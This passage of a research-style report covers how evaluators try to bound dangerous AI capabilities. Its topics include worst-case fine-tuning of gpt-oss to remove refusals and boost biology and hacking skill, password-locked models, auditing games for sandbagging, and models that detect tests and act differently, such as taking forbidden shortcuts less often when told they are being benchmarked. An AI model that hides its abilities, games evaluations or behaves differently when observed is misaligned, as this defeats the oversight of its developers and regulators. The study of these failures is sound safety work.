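The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained it to search the web while answering biology questions. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. They compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with those of three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

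| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of fine-tuning | Substantial gains on several tests | A slight gain, within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one of four internal tests, worse on the rest | No better on any test |
| Compared with open-weight models | Generally the best, often by a small margin | Not compared |
| Remaining weakness | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | No simulated network attack completed without hints |

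Much of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and from using the browser. On one set of long questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the expert score of about 20%.

The model's weakness at finding errors in protocols is better evidence of a limit. Wallace and colleagues noticed it early and built training data to fix it, but the model still scored below the expert baseline of 54%. SecureBio, an outside group, helped run four more biology tests, on which the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 on average.

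The model did not refuse hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and web browsing hardly helped. Even after training, the agent did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. The researchers also tried supervised training on successful runs by a stronger internal model, and having the agent choose among several possible next steps. None of these methods added more than four percentage points.

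They estimated what retrying would achieve by fitting the formula

success after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the success rate on one attempt and α allows for the similarity between attempts. If attempts are independent, α is 1. On the professional-level challenges, the fitted curve reached 75% only after 367 attempts. To see how much similarity matters, suppose that p were 20%. Seven independent attempts would be enough to pass 75%, but with an α of 0.31 it would take about 367. An attacker who can practise on a private copy of some software might make that many attempts, while one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

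OpenAI says the results contributed to its decision to release the weights, and that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the fine-tuning beforehand. The argument was largely a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" capability threshold in both fields. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did not exceed o3 overall.

The comparison is only as reliable as the judgement about o3, which was close in biology. METR (2025), which reviewed the study's method for OpenAI, noted that o3 exceeded the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except the protocol test. OpenAI told METR that it had internal thresholds for "High", but did not share them or explain how it chose them. Outsiders therefore can't work out how much better gpt-oss would have to become to reach "High".

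### Whether the developer's attempt covers everyone else's

OpenAI had better training methods than almost any attacker, and it knew how it had built its model. If its researchers couldn't make the model much better at hacking, a criminal group using similar data and methods would probably fail too.

The study is weaker evidence about what someone with better data could achieve, because OpenAI's skill at training does not make up for what its data lacked. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and incomplete, and that their hacking data contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. A security agency has data on such flaws, and some biology companies have years of private laboratory records.

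The study also left some methods largely untested. Its scaffolds were simple, and Wallace and colleagues mention earlier work in which agents that delegate to other agents did better. They also did no further pre-training, which could give the model more knowledge of biology. OpenAI had roughly halved several sources of biological text in the original training data, so an attacker might try to restore it. There was some evidence that this would bring no quick gain, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction.

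Many of gpt-oss's failures at hacking came from general faults, such as poor time management and abandoning a promising approach too soon. OpenAI did not expect hacking practice to fix these faults, because the model had already had extensive training as an agent. But they are not gaps in its knowledge of security, so someone who found a better way to train agents in general might also make it a better hacker without collecting more hacking data.

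METR's review made the attempt more thorough, though METR did not fine-tune the model itself. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. One led OpenAI to add training data that more closely resembled the protocol test. OpenAI had asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days using obtainable data, so METR could not recommend a long data-collection programme.

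METR also noted that actors with more resources than OpenAI's imagined attacker were outside its remit. It gave the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model and publishes the new weights for others to develop further. Even if the start-up meant no harm, its work would give attackers a better starting point than the one OpenAI tested. OpenAI's study therefore supports a bound on what attackers with ordinary data could do soon after release, but provides much less evidence about states or specialist companies.

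### A budget of eight GPU-hours

A small budget is sometimes enough to improve a model. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) asked how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent with eight H100 GPU-hours, which they estimated would cost less than $36. They allowed no help from a person or a stronger model. The agent used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model, and they tested it on 36 high-school-level tasks from InterCode-CTF.

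The original agent solved 58% of the tasks on a single attempt. Within the budget, the best strategy improved on this by more than 40%, which implies a success rate above 81%. Most of that gain came from methods other than fine-tuning. The most effective strategy was to have the model revise its instructions after each failure, and retrying without changes also helped a lot. Unlike the baseline, the improved figure allows for many attempts. Eight GPU-hours were enough for 15 rounds of revision or up to 33 plain retries.

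For the fine-tuning experiment, the agent tried each of 54 practice tasks once and solved 33. Wei and colleagues then trained the model on the records of its successes. Gathering the records, training and testing took 7.1 GPU-hours, or about $32 at the same price. The tuned model did consistently better than the original on the 36 new tasks.

After ten passes through the same records instead of five, the model was more often right on its first attempt at the practice tasks, but it did worse when it could make many attempts, because its attempts had become more alike. An evaluator who measured only first attempts might therefore choose the version that is less useful to an attacker who can keep retrying. That version can be more useful against a live system that locks the account after a few failures, because the attacker then gets little benefit from variety.

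Such a small budget could improve the score because the tasks gave a clear signal of success and the model could already solve many of them. The model could collect its own training examples without a human expert, and the training mainly had to make an existing skill more reliable. The same method would not help with a task the model never solves, because there would be no successful records to train on. The study shows that a test without this kind of low-budget fine-tuning can understate how reliably a model performs, but it tells us much less about whether training could give the model a new dangerous skill.

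Wei and colleagues compared their approach with seven earlier evaluations, none of which had included this kind of self-training. One of the seven was the test of o1 that AISI and its American counterpart ran before the model's release.

### How results change with more and better data

Few published studies measure a dangerous capability against the amount of fine-tuning. One that does is Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*. They trained open-weight models on examples written by stronger models and tested them on eight dangerous chemistry tasks. They measured the share of the gap between the two models that training closed:

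share recovered = (tuned score − original score) / (stronger model's score − original score).

If the open-weight model scores 20 before training and 40 after, and the stronger model scores 70, training has recovered 40% of the gap.

On some tasks the score levelled off at 500 fine-tuning examples, while on others it was still rising at 10,000. An evaluator who used only 500 would have found the approximate limit of this method for some tasks and stopped far too early for others, and could not have told from the final scores alone which tasks were which.

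Examples from a better model also helped. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, recovered about 39% of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when trained on examples that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written. Starting from the same original weights, it recovered 71% of that gap when trained on examples from the newer Claude 4 Opus.

The figures depend on the grading method. When Kaunismaa and colleagues counted technical keywords instead of comparing answers in detail, the 39% figure rose to about 62%. The keyword method detected only about a tenth of the mistakes they had planted in good answers, while the detailed comparison detected about half. A grader that misses mistakes can make fine-tuning look more successful than it was. It can also hide a real improvement if the training makes answers more accurate without changing their vocabulary.

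Public evidence that a third party has fine-tuned a frontier model before its release is also scarce. In the best-documented cases, the developer does the training and outsiders review the method or test the model in other ways. For example, Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) reports the company's fine-tuning study of worst-case capabilities in Inkling, an open-weight model, and separate early testing by four outside organisations, including Apollo Research. Outside evaluators, who have the least commercial interest in a reassuring result, therefore seldom do the fine-tuning tests that matter most for open-weight models.

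### What it means when fine-tuning fails

When fine-tuning doesn't produce a dangerous capability, the evaluator has to look at both the final scores and how they changed during training.

| Practice score | Score on new tasks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Flat | Faulty training, unsuitable data, or tasks far too hard for the model |
| Rising | Flat | Memorisation, or practice tasks too unlike the test |
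| Rising | Still rising at the end | Training stopped too early |
| Levelled off | Levelled off | A limit for this data and method |

Only the last pattern gives much support to an upper bound. An evaluator can look for it by training on several amounts of data. Suppose that a model scores 16% after 1,000 examples, 20% after 2,000 and 24% after 4,000, and that the evaluator would consider 50% dangerous. The model has not reached the threshold, but each doubling of the data adds four points. If that continued, it would reach 50% after another six and a half doublings:

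4,000 × 2^6.5 ≈ 362,000 examples.

People may not be able to write this many examples, but a stronger model might. Extrapolating this far is unreliable, but so is assuming that the score would have stopped at 24%. If it had stayed at 24% from 2,000 examples onward, more of the same data would probably have made little difference.

Even a curve that has levelled off applies only to data of the quality used. The results for Llama show how much the source of the examples can matter. An evaluator claiming a limit should therefore compare data from several sources, including the best data that the attacker they are concerned about could get. For a rare skill, the evaluator may have no good examples, in which case a failure mostly reflects the lack of data.

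A test that is too small can also produce a null result. The study by Wei and colleagues used 36 tasks, each worth 2.8 percentage points, so a real gain of two or three points could easily go unnoticed. The slight improvement in hacking that OpenAI measured was within the margin of error, so the data are compatible with either no gain or a modest one.

As a positive control, evaluators can use the same training method to teach a harmless skill of similar difficulty. OpenAI's biology results partly serve this purpose, since the same training software produced large gains there. But much of those gains came from removing refusals and using a browser, so they are weaker evidence that the software could have taught the model new hacking skills.

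### Closed models and weights that others hold

For a closed model, an upper bound only has to account for what users can do through the developer's servers. If the developer offers fine-tuning, it can screen the data and close the service when someone discovers a better elicitation method. Neither measure helps once someone has stolen the weights.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers can divide the work without ever meeting, whereas someone who steals weights has to work alone or with a few others. Tse and colleagues, from the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware to fine-tune, so most people can't fine-tune them, but a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish a version that ordinary users can download.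 Tse and colleagues therefore recommend judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could get from it, and they treat worst-case fine-tuning as a necessary step before release.

The bound also has to hold after the model is released. Llama's results improved when the training examples came from a model released less than a year after the first teacher. Training may also become cheaper, and a developer can't recall a released model if a later test gives a more worrying result.

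Removing dangerous material from a model's original training data may make a bound last longer. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted harmful fine-tuning much better than models that developers had patched afterwards. Their explanation is that nobody can reactivate a capability the model never learned. A user can still supply the missing information through a search tool, so evaluators have to test the model with such tools too.

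Old weights also matter less over time. In five years, an attacker will probably prefer a newer open-weight model to gpt-oss, even if people have become much better at fine-tuning gpt-oss by then. This is one reason developers ask how much a release adds to what is already available. Thinking Machines Lab concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, and OpenAI made a similar comparison.

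But OpenAI had fine-tuned only its own model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates the worst-case abilities of the other open-weight models, which makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. They also warn that small increases can add up when developers make such comparisons repeatedly. If each of ten releases scores three points above the best model already available, every developer can say that its own release adds little, but the score rises by 30 points in total. A developer therefore also needs to know how close the fine-tuned model is to a fixed danger threshold.

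Some developers delay publishing a model's weights, which can't be undone. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners tested GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before wider access through an API, and the developer released the full weights only after the safety evaluations. A developer could let an outside team fine-tune the model during this delay, while it can still decide not to publish the weights.

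## Experiments on models with known hidden capabilities

Researchers don't know how well an ordinary model could do with perfect elicitation, so they can't tell how far fine-tuning or any other method falls short. To get around this, they build models whose ability they know in advance. They train a model that is good at some task to do badly unless a password appears in its instructions, then try to recover the ability without the password.

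Kaunismaa and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a stronger model their training closed. For a password-locked model, the corresponding gap is between its own scores with and without the password. If the model scores 20% without the password, 60% with it and 50% after an elicitation method is applied, the method has recovered 75% of the hidden ability. A password-locked model can also serve as the positive control that Kaur asks for, and it is a more demanding test than a model that shows its ability openly.

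### How many examples it takes

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They define a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. For a translation task, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a dictionary is not. A capability is hidden from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that works. The experiments therefore measure how well an elicitation method recovers what the right prompt could have reached, not what new tools or extensive further training might add.

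The main experiments used models with about 7 billion weights and tried to unlock them by fine-tuning on good worked examples:

| Task | Problems in the dataset | Good examples needed | Ability recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | Often one | Nearly all |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | Often one | Nearly all |
| Explaining what is wrong with a program | 3,726 | A few | Well short of all |
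| Multiple-choice questions | 15,439 | A few hundred | Nearly all |

Training on 512 examples was not much better than training on four, except on the multiple-choice questions. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written answer gives the model more to learn from and is harder to memorise. A choice among four letters carries at most two bits of information.

Recovery failed in three situations. One was the program-explaining task, where the model apparently could not imitate the reference answers well. When the examples came instead from the strong model whose performance the password restores, the score rose almost to its known ceiling. An outside evaluator would not have such examples.

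The second failure came from poor examples. Models trained on answers by Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but often remained far below their known ability, however many examples they saw. An evaluator who plotted the score against the number of examples would have seen the score level off and might have mistaken that level for the model's limit. Greenblatt and colleagues think this result weakens Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities, which used fine-tuning on answers from an earlier Claude.

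The third failure came from reinforcement learning. In one version, the researchers graded 640 of the model's answers in each of 50 rounds (32,000 in total) and trained it on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the ability on the two programming tasks but worked much less well on mathematics, where the locked model almost never found a good solution. Reinforcement learning also failed on the models that Jang and colleagues had trained to resist it.

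### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to build models that would resist clever prompts, so their work provides little evidence about prompting. Hofstätter and others built more resistant models for *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Taylor, Black and colleagues report in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) that fine-tuning could recover these models' abilities, but activation steering failed. Steering means altering a model's internal calculations while it runs to push its behaviour in some direction.

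Prompting methods, such as showing the model solved examples or writing the beginning of its answer, gave mixed results. On multiple-choice questions about weapons of mass destruction, they recovered the hidden ability of ordinary password-locked models, and combining several of them worked quite well even on the resistant models. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning on the task or training the model not to refuse recovered the resistant models' hidden ability.

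Multiple-choice questions were thus the hardest case for fine-tuning in the 2024 study but the easiest for prompting in this one. Prompting may work better on these questions because the model needs to produce only one correct letter, whereas in programming it has to write a whole program without reverting to its weaker behavior. Many of the dangerous tasks that concern evaluators, such as breaking into a network, are more like programming. An evaluator who finds that prompting recovers a model's hidden ability on multiple-choice questions shouldn't assume that it would do the same when the model works as an agent.

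### The auditing games

In these experiments, the people doing the elicitation knew that the model had hidden capabilities, which a real evaluator wouldn't know. AISI therefore ran a blind test with Anthropic and the research nonprofit FAR.AI. One team of three or four people prepared five models, and a second team of the same size had to identify which ones were underperforming and on which tasks.

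Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, scored at least ten percentage points lower on at least one task without their passwords. The other three performed normally, though two of them had unusual behaviors, such as switching languages partway through an answer. After a practice round, the testers had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them. They then had another 80 person-hours during which they could also fine-tune the models on up to 16 examples.

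| Model | What was true | Testers' confidence in underperformance, before training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Normal | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Normal | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Normal | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the testers classified only Oak correctly. They said they were confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In the second phase, they classified Cedar and Maple correctly but changed their answer on Oak, so they scored two out of five. They would have scored three by calling every model normal. Their stated confidence is probably exaggerated, since they got credit for catching a model only if they were at least 90% sure.

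With one team and five models, the scores are weak evidence. Tossing a coin for each model would get at most one right about 19% of the time. The testers' specific mistakes are more informative.

Yew was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, padded to look larger. The testers already had Llama 3.1 8B as a trusted model for comparison, but they did not recognise it. They expected Yew to be more capable, so they were suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed. Evaluators' guesses about a new model's capabilities can lead them to mistake ordinary weakness for deliberate underperformance, and could also lead them to make the opposite mistake.

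Prompting was the most misleading method. The testers tried many instructions and looked for unusually large gains, but some of the normal models gained more than Cedar did, even from prompts unrelated to the task. Reading Cedar's answers turned up nothing suspicious either. The testers also used probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. The probes gave the right answer for Cedar but false alarms on Baobab, and the testers did not rely on them. Evaluators with only API access can't use probes.

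### Removing underperformance without detecting it

Fine-tuning on the tested task was the method that worked. For each task, the testers took one correct solution by a stronger model, trained the tested model on it for many passes, and kept the version that improved most. This raised Cedar's score even higher than the password did. The testers ran out of time before trying it on hacking tasks, but Taylor and colleagues later found that it would have raised Oak's score on them by about 35 points.

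Oak's password raised its score on those tasks by only 13 points. The training recovered about 270% of that gain, which makes no sense if the password score is Oak's full ability. The single example may have taught Oak something new, or Oak's original model may have been under-elicited. Keeping the best of several versions also exaggerates the gain somewhat. The "known" ability in these experiments is only a lower bound, so a method that recovers all of it may still miss some of what the model can do.

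Normal models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the trusted model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. Most models reached nearly 100% at noughts and crosses, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could repeat the moves it had been shown. These gains made it hard to tell whether a model had been holding back or had learned something new.

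Someone setting an upper bound on a model's capabilities mostly doesn't need to know whether it underperformed on purpose. If one example raises the model's score by 20 points, the old score was too low as an estimate of what others could achieve. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers investigate training models on the evaluated tasks to remove underperformance, even when nobody can detect it. The cause still matters for other decisions, since a model that underperforms on purpose may be untrustworthy in other ways.

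The training has to cover the right task. Fine-tuning Cedar on a science question raised its hacking score by 17 points, but fine-tuning Oak on a reasoning task raised its reasoning score by 7 points and left its hacking no better. In the 2024 study, training on examples from one subject usually unlocked the others, even when each had a different password, but those models had locks on all the subjects, whereas Oak hid only one kind of skill. An evaluator therefore can't count on harmless programming examples to bring out biology skills if those are the only ones the model hides.

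Training Cedar and Oak not to refuse didn't help either, and their scores generally fell. This kind of training had worked in The Elicitation Game, but Taylor and colleagues note that earlier studies often used training data much closer to the tests. On this evidence, evaluators can't rely on a helpful-only model to reveal a concealed ability.

To elicit a dangerous capability, then, an evaluator needs permission to fine-tune the model and at least one correct example of the dangerous task. Outside evaluators rarely have that permission. Correct examples may not exist for open-ended research, or for skills at which the model is better than the people who would write the examples. Taylor and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning when evaluators can judge an answer but not write one. But here again, the model may never produce a good answer for training to strengthen.

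### Whether artificial hiding resembles the natural kind

One objection to these experiments is that researchers built the underperformance into the models. A password-locked model follows a simple rule, while underperformance outside these experiments may depend on a model's situation in much more complicated ways. Earlier research also suggests that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that more fine-tuning can easily undo. If so, fine-tuning on a single example may restore the hidden capability only because the lock is superficial.

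Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether the way an ability is hidden affects how hard it is to recover, using very small models that learned to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. They locked some models by fine-tuning and trained others from scratch in the locked state. The models trained from scratch needed two to four times as many examples to unlock to the same extent, but the total was still small enough for an evaluator to supply easily. It is unknown whether the same holds for a model thousands of times larger.

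Underperformance in real models may also be harder to undo. The researchers had trained the original models to be good at the hidden task, which may have made the skill easier to elicit. A real model that reasons about its situation might also recognise an elicitation attempt and adapt to it, for example by doing well on tasks that look like training while continuing to underperform elsewhere.

However, detection might be easier in real cases. Training had already determined when Cedar and Oak would underperform, so they didn't have to work it out. A real model might have to reason about this in writing, where a monitor could catch it. Taylor and colleagues thought that the models of the time probably couldn't sandbag undetectably without special training, though they gave no strong assurance of this. Sandbagging may therefore be easier to catch, but harder to remove, than the auditing games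 suggest.

Researchers still study artificial models because they know of only a few natural elicitation failures, such as a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, and in most such cases they can't verify the model's true ability. Artificial models at least show which elicitation methods fail under fairly mild conditions. If prompting misses an ability that one worked example can restore, its failure on an unfamiliar model is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. The experiments are better for ruling out a method than for certifying it, because a method that succeeds on a password-locked model could still fail on a harder real case.

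### How often models suspect a test

An upper bound assumes that the model did not underperform on purpose. For the leading models, evaluators can no longer support this assumption by arguing that the models can't tell a test from ordinary use and so can't hold back only during tests. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

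Other measurements give lower figures because they count different things. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reported that the earlier Claude Mythos Preview privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used a stricter measure, counting a transcript only if the model's internal activity links its awareness of a test to a concrete choice. By this measure the rate was 43%, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

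A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't by itself show that it underperformed. Students usually try harder when they know they are taking an exam. If a model that was deliberately underperforming would suspect a test in 99% of runs, and an honest model would in 96%, then seeing suspicion in a run multiplies the odds of deliberate underperformance by only 99/96, or about 1.03.

Comparing runs with and without suspicion isn't much better. If a model showed suspicion in 96% of AISI's 355 runs on hacking tasks, only about 14 runs without suspicion would remain for comparison. A success rate near 50% in those runs would have a margin of error of about 26 percentage points. Those runs might also involve unusual tasks, perhaps the easiest or most realistic ones.

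A better experiment keeps the task the same and changes only the cues that it is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this for cheating by adding one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while for Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57% to 53%. This was quick, tentative work on a single environment, and it measured conduct rather than ability, because Fable 5.2 was just as able to take the shortcut in both conditions.

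Evaluators could run the same comparison on a test of dangerous capability and see whether the score drops when the model has more reason to suspect it is being tested. A second set of 355 runs on AISI's hacking tasks would be fairly cheap. If the runs were independent and the model solved about half the tasks, even a 7-point difference would be within the margin of error, so the comparison could reliably detect only a fairly large drop. It would also miss underperformance in a model that already suspected a test without the extra line. For such a model, evaluators would have to make the original task more realistic or fine-tune the model on correct examples.

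## How safety margins and rules turn test results into stated limits

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before anyone has settled these doubts. They often compare a test result with a capability threshold, but a direct comparison would leave out any capability the test missed. A safety margin allows for that capability, though its size is hard to justify. Suppose that a score of 50% would be dangerous and that better elicitation might add 15 points. The evaluator can add 15 points to the measured score or require the model to score below 35%, and the verdict will be the same.

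### METR's example protocol

METR's example protocol covers risks from AI systems that act on their own. A small team with a few million dollars should be able to complete it in about a month. The team elicits the model's abilities on practice tasks, runs it on test tasks and combines the results into one score. It then adjusts the score for improvements that may come later and compares the adjusted score with a threshold for the action the developer wants to take.

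The size of the adjustment depends on what the developer plans to do. A developer who plans to publish the weights has to allow for other people's fine-tuning, while one who plans to train a larger model has to allow for what that model could do if someone stole it.

METR sorts the tasks into levels, so that level 0 tasks take a person one to four minutes and each later level takes four times as long. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level and adds up the averages to get L. The score, in hours, is

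H = 4^L / 60.

For example, a model might solve all tasks at level 0, 90% at level 1, 60% at level 2, 30% at level 3 and none beyond that. L is then 2.8, and the score is about 49 minutes. If better elicitation added only 10 percentage points at each of levels 1 to 3, L would be 3.1 and the score about 74 minutes, a horizon about 50% longer.

To account for chance, METR also specifies that a team that wants to be 95% confident a model is below a threshold has to keep rerunning the tasks until the whole confidence interval is below it, with a correction for having chosen when to stop. Otherwise the team has to treat the model as above the threshold. The token budget for each task should be worth at least twice the human labour the task would require, though few evaluations come close to that.

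METR was willing to state only a very conservative limit. If a model scored below one hour, METR thought it unlikely that releasing it, or training a successor with up to four times the effective compute, would carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm. METR did not yet have a rule for higher scores that it felt able to defend. GPT-5's time horizon, on a later and somewhat different measure, was more than two hours, so the one-hour limit is no use for today's leading models.

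### Projecting along a curve

An evaluator who has measured how the score grows with the token budget can calculate part of the margin. The following example is invented. A model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks at the evaluators' budget and gains 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. The actors of concern can spend 100 times as much per run, and the evaluators allow 8 points for better scaffolds. If s is the measured score, g the gain per tenfold increase, r the ratio of the two budgets and a the allowance for scaffolds, the projected score is

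s + g × log₁₀(r) + a = 20 + 10 × 2 + 8 = 48%.

The danger threshold is 50%, so the model passes by two points. It passes only because the evaluators assumed that the slope stays the same, that the gains from tokens and scaffolds simply add up, and that nobody fine-tunes the model. Small changes to these assumptions reverse the verdict:

| Changed assumption | Projected score |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
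| The score stops rising after the first tenfold increase | 38% |
| The slope is 12 points instead of 10 | 52% |
| Fine-tuning adds 5 points | 53% |
| The score follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve | 55% |
| A better scaffold multiplies the score by 1.4 | 56% |
| The actors can spend 1,000 times as much | 58% |

From a low score, a logistic curve projects larger gains than a straight line, which may look like the neutral choice. A logistic curve is steepest at 50%, so a model that gains 10 points per tenfold increase when it scores 20% will gain faster as it approaches 50%. Two tenfold increases then take it to about 47%, compared with 40% on a straight line, before any allowance for scaffolds.

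The scaffold allowance has a similar problem. A rise from 20% to 28% is a gain of 8 points, but also a gain by a factor of 1.4. If the factor carries over to the larger budget, the score rises from 40% to 56%. The error can also go the other way. Extra tokens and a better scaffold may fix the same failed runs, and counting both gains in full would then overstate the total.

Sampling error alone could exceed the two points. If the 20% came from 355 independent runs, the number AISI made per model on its hacking tasks, its margin of error would be about 4 points. The slope is even less certain. A similar number of runs in an earlier example gave a range of 4 to 16 points per tenfold increase, which would put the projection anywhere from 36% to 60%. The evaluators could honestly report that range, along with the budget ratio and the absence of fine-tuning, but not that the model is below the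 threshold.

A better remedy is to shorten the extrapolation. If the evaluators repeat the test with ten times the tokens, only one tenfold increase is left to project, so an error in the slope shifts the projection half as much. If the original runs cost $10 each, the larger test would cost up to $35,500, which is a small sum for a decision about releasing a leading model.

AISI's planned "minimum informative budgets" would turn this into a rule. The model in the example is still gaining 10 points per tenfold increase in budget, so evaluators would probably have to raise its budget before treating the result as informative about its limits. AISI already reports reliability and reach (the hardest tasks a model can do) at different budgets, which helps readers tell a weak model from one that ran out of tokens. The planned rule can't establish a model's limits on its own, because a curve may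 also go flat when a poor scaffold leaves the agent repeating itself, and a budget that is large enough in one scaffold may be too small in another.

### Easier tasks as an early warning

Developers can build a safety margin into the difficulty of a test instead of adding points to the score. They choose tasks that a model should be able to complete long before it becomes dangerous, and prepare stronger protections when a model completes them.

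Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) used this method for AI research. One of its thresholds was the ability to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. Anthropic considered it sufficient to test whether a model could do something easier, a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that could not do those tasks was presumably far from replacing a researcher. Once a model could do them, Anthropic would begin testing for the full threshold and aim to have stronger security in place or nearly in place.

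When a developer tests a model on tasks easier than the dangerous one, nobody has to estimate how many points better elicitation would add. The evaluator only has to believe that it would not take a model from failing at an afternoon's programming to doing a researcher's job. But these tests stop giving a warning once leading models can do the easier tasks. The developer then has to test for the dangerous capability itself, which is harder and slower. In November 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person 2 hours 42 minutes.

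METR's website has a framework template for developers whose models are behind the leading ones, which applies a safety margin to ordinary benchmarks. The developer sets "pre-hazard thresholds" at deliberately cautious scores and takes the full set of precautions if a model exceeds them. It also uses smaller models to estimate how much training computation would take a future model past the thresholds. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds have much the same purpose, but their margin also has to cover the other models the company develops before the next regular test.

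### Expiry dates and retesting

A margin shrinks over time even if nobody changes the model. In the invented example, the projection reaches 50% when the actors can afford about 158 times the evaluators' tokens instead of 100 times. If the price of tokens halved every eight months, an actor with a fixed amount of money could afford that many in a little over five months. Better scaffolds would shorten that time. The evaluators should therefore give the claim an expiry date less than five months away.

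Anthropic's policy has gone through several ways of handling this. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records most of them:

| Period | Margin and elicitation | When to reassess |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to October 2024 | A sixfold buffer, and 1% of compute spent on elicitation | After three months of improvements |
| October 2024 to February 2026 | Match the expected efforts of adversaries, with informal estimates of later gains | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of improvements |
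| Since February 2026 | A reasoned assessment of risk, with no fixed buffer | Every three to six months, plus updates for much stronger models |

Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, so three times the hardware and three times the efficiency make a ninefold increase.

The sixfold buffer was probably too small to cover the gains from better elicitation. Based on Davidson and colleagues' estimates, one good technique could have used up the whole buffer, leaving no room for a second technique or a larger model.

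Anthropic dropped the figure for a different reason. It concluded that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to say how large the buffer should be, and that specific methods soon become outdated. It had also found that testing every three months pushed its teams to favor frequent evaluations over thorough ones. Short expiry dates can therefore weaken the evidence, because a hurried retest may be worse evidence than the older test it replaces.

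Under the 2025 version, six months of progress in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods was enough to trigger a new comprehensive assessment, even of an existing model. Anthropic now covers all its publicly available models in its regular Risk Reports, but while more capable models trigger extra updates between reports, better ways of using an old model do not. Each report describes the situation up to 30 days before publication, so with six months between reports, a reader could be relying on facts that are seven months old. At the price trend above, that would add 2.6 points to the projection in the invented example, enough to cross the threshold.

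thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, made a similar complaint about the August 2026 report, which covered events up to 15 July. A delay of a month would have seemed fine a year earlier, he wrote, but now it seemed like quite a while.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic commit to

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes close to ideal elicitation. OpenAI aims to approximate the full capability that its assumed adversary could extract. It tests with the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available. If it plans to release the weights, it also fine-tunes the model. OpenAI acknowledges that any one-time elicitation gives "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

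OpenAI's framework says the company will "incorporate this uncertainty" into its assessments, but it gives no safety margin or method for setting one. OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with an indicative threshold chosen in advance. If the model stays below those thresholds, the company's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks the dangerous capability and recommend nothing further. Deeper studies, such as laboratory experiments and tests by outside evaluators, are optional at that point. Automated tests alone can therefore end the inquiry, and if an indicative threshold is set too high, a poorly elicited model could be judged to lack a capability it has.

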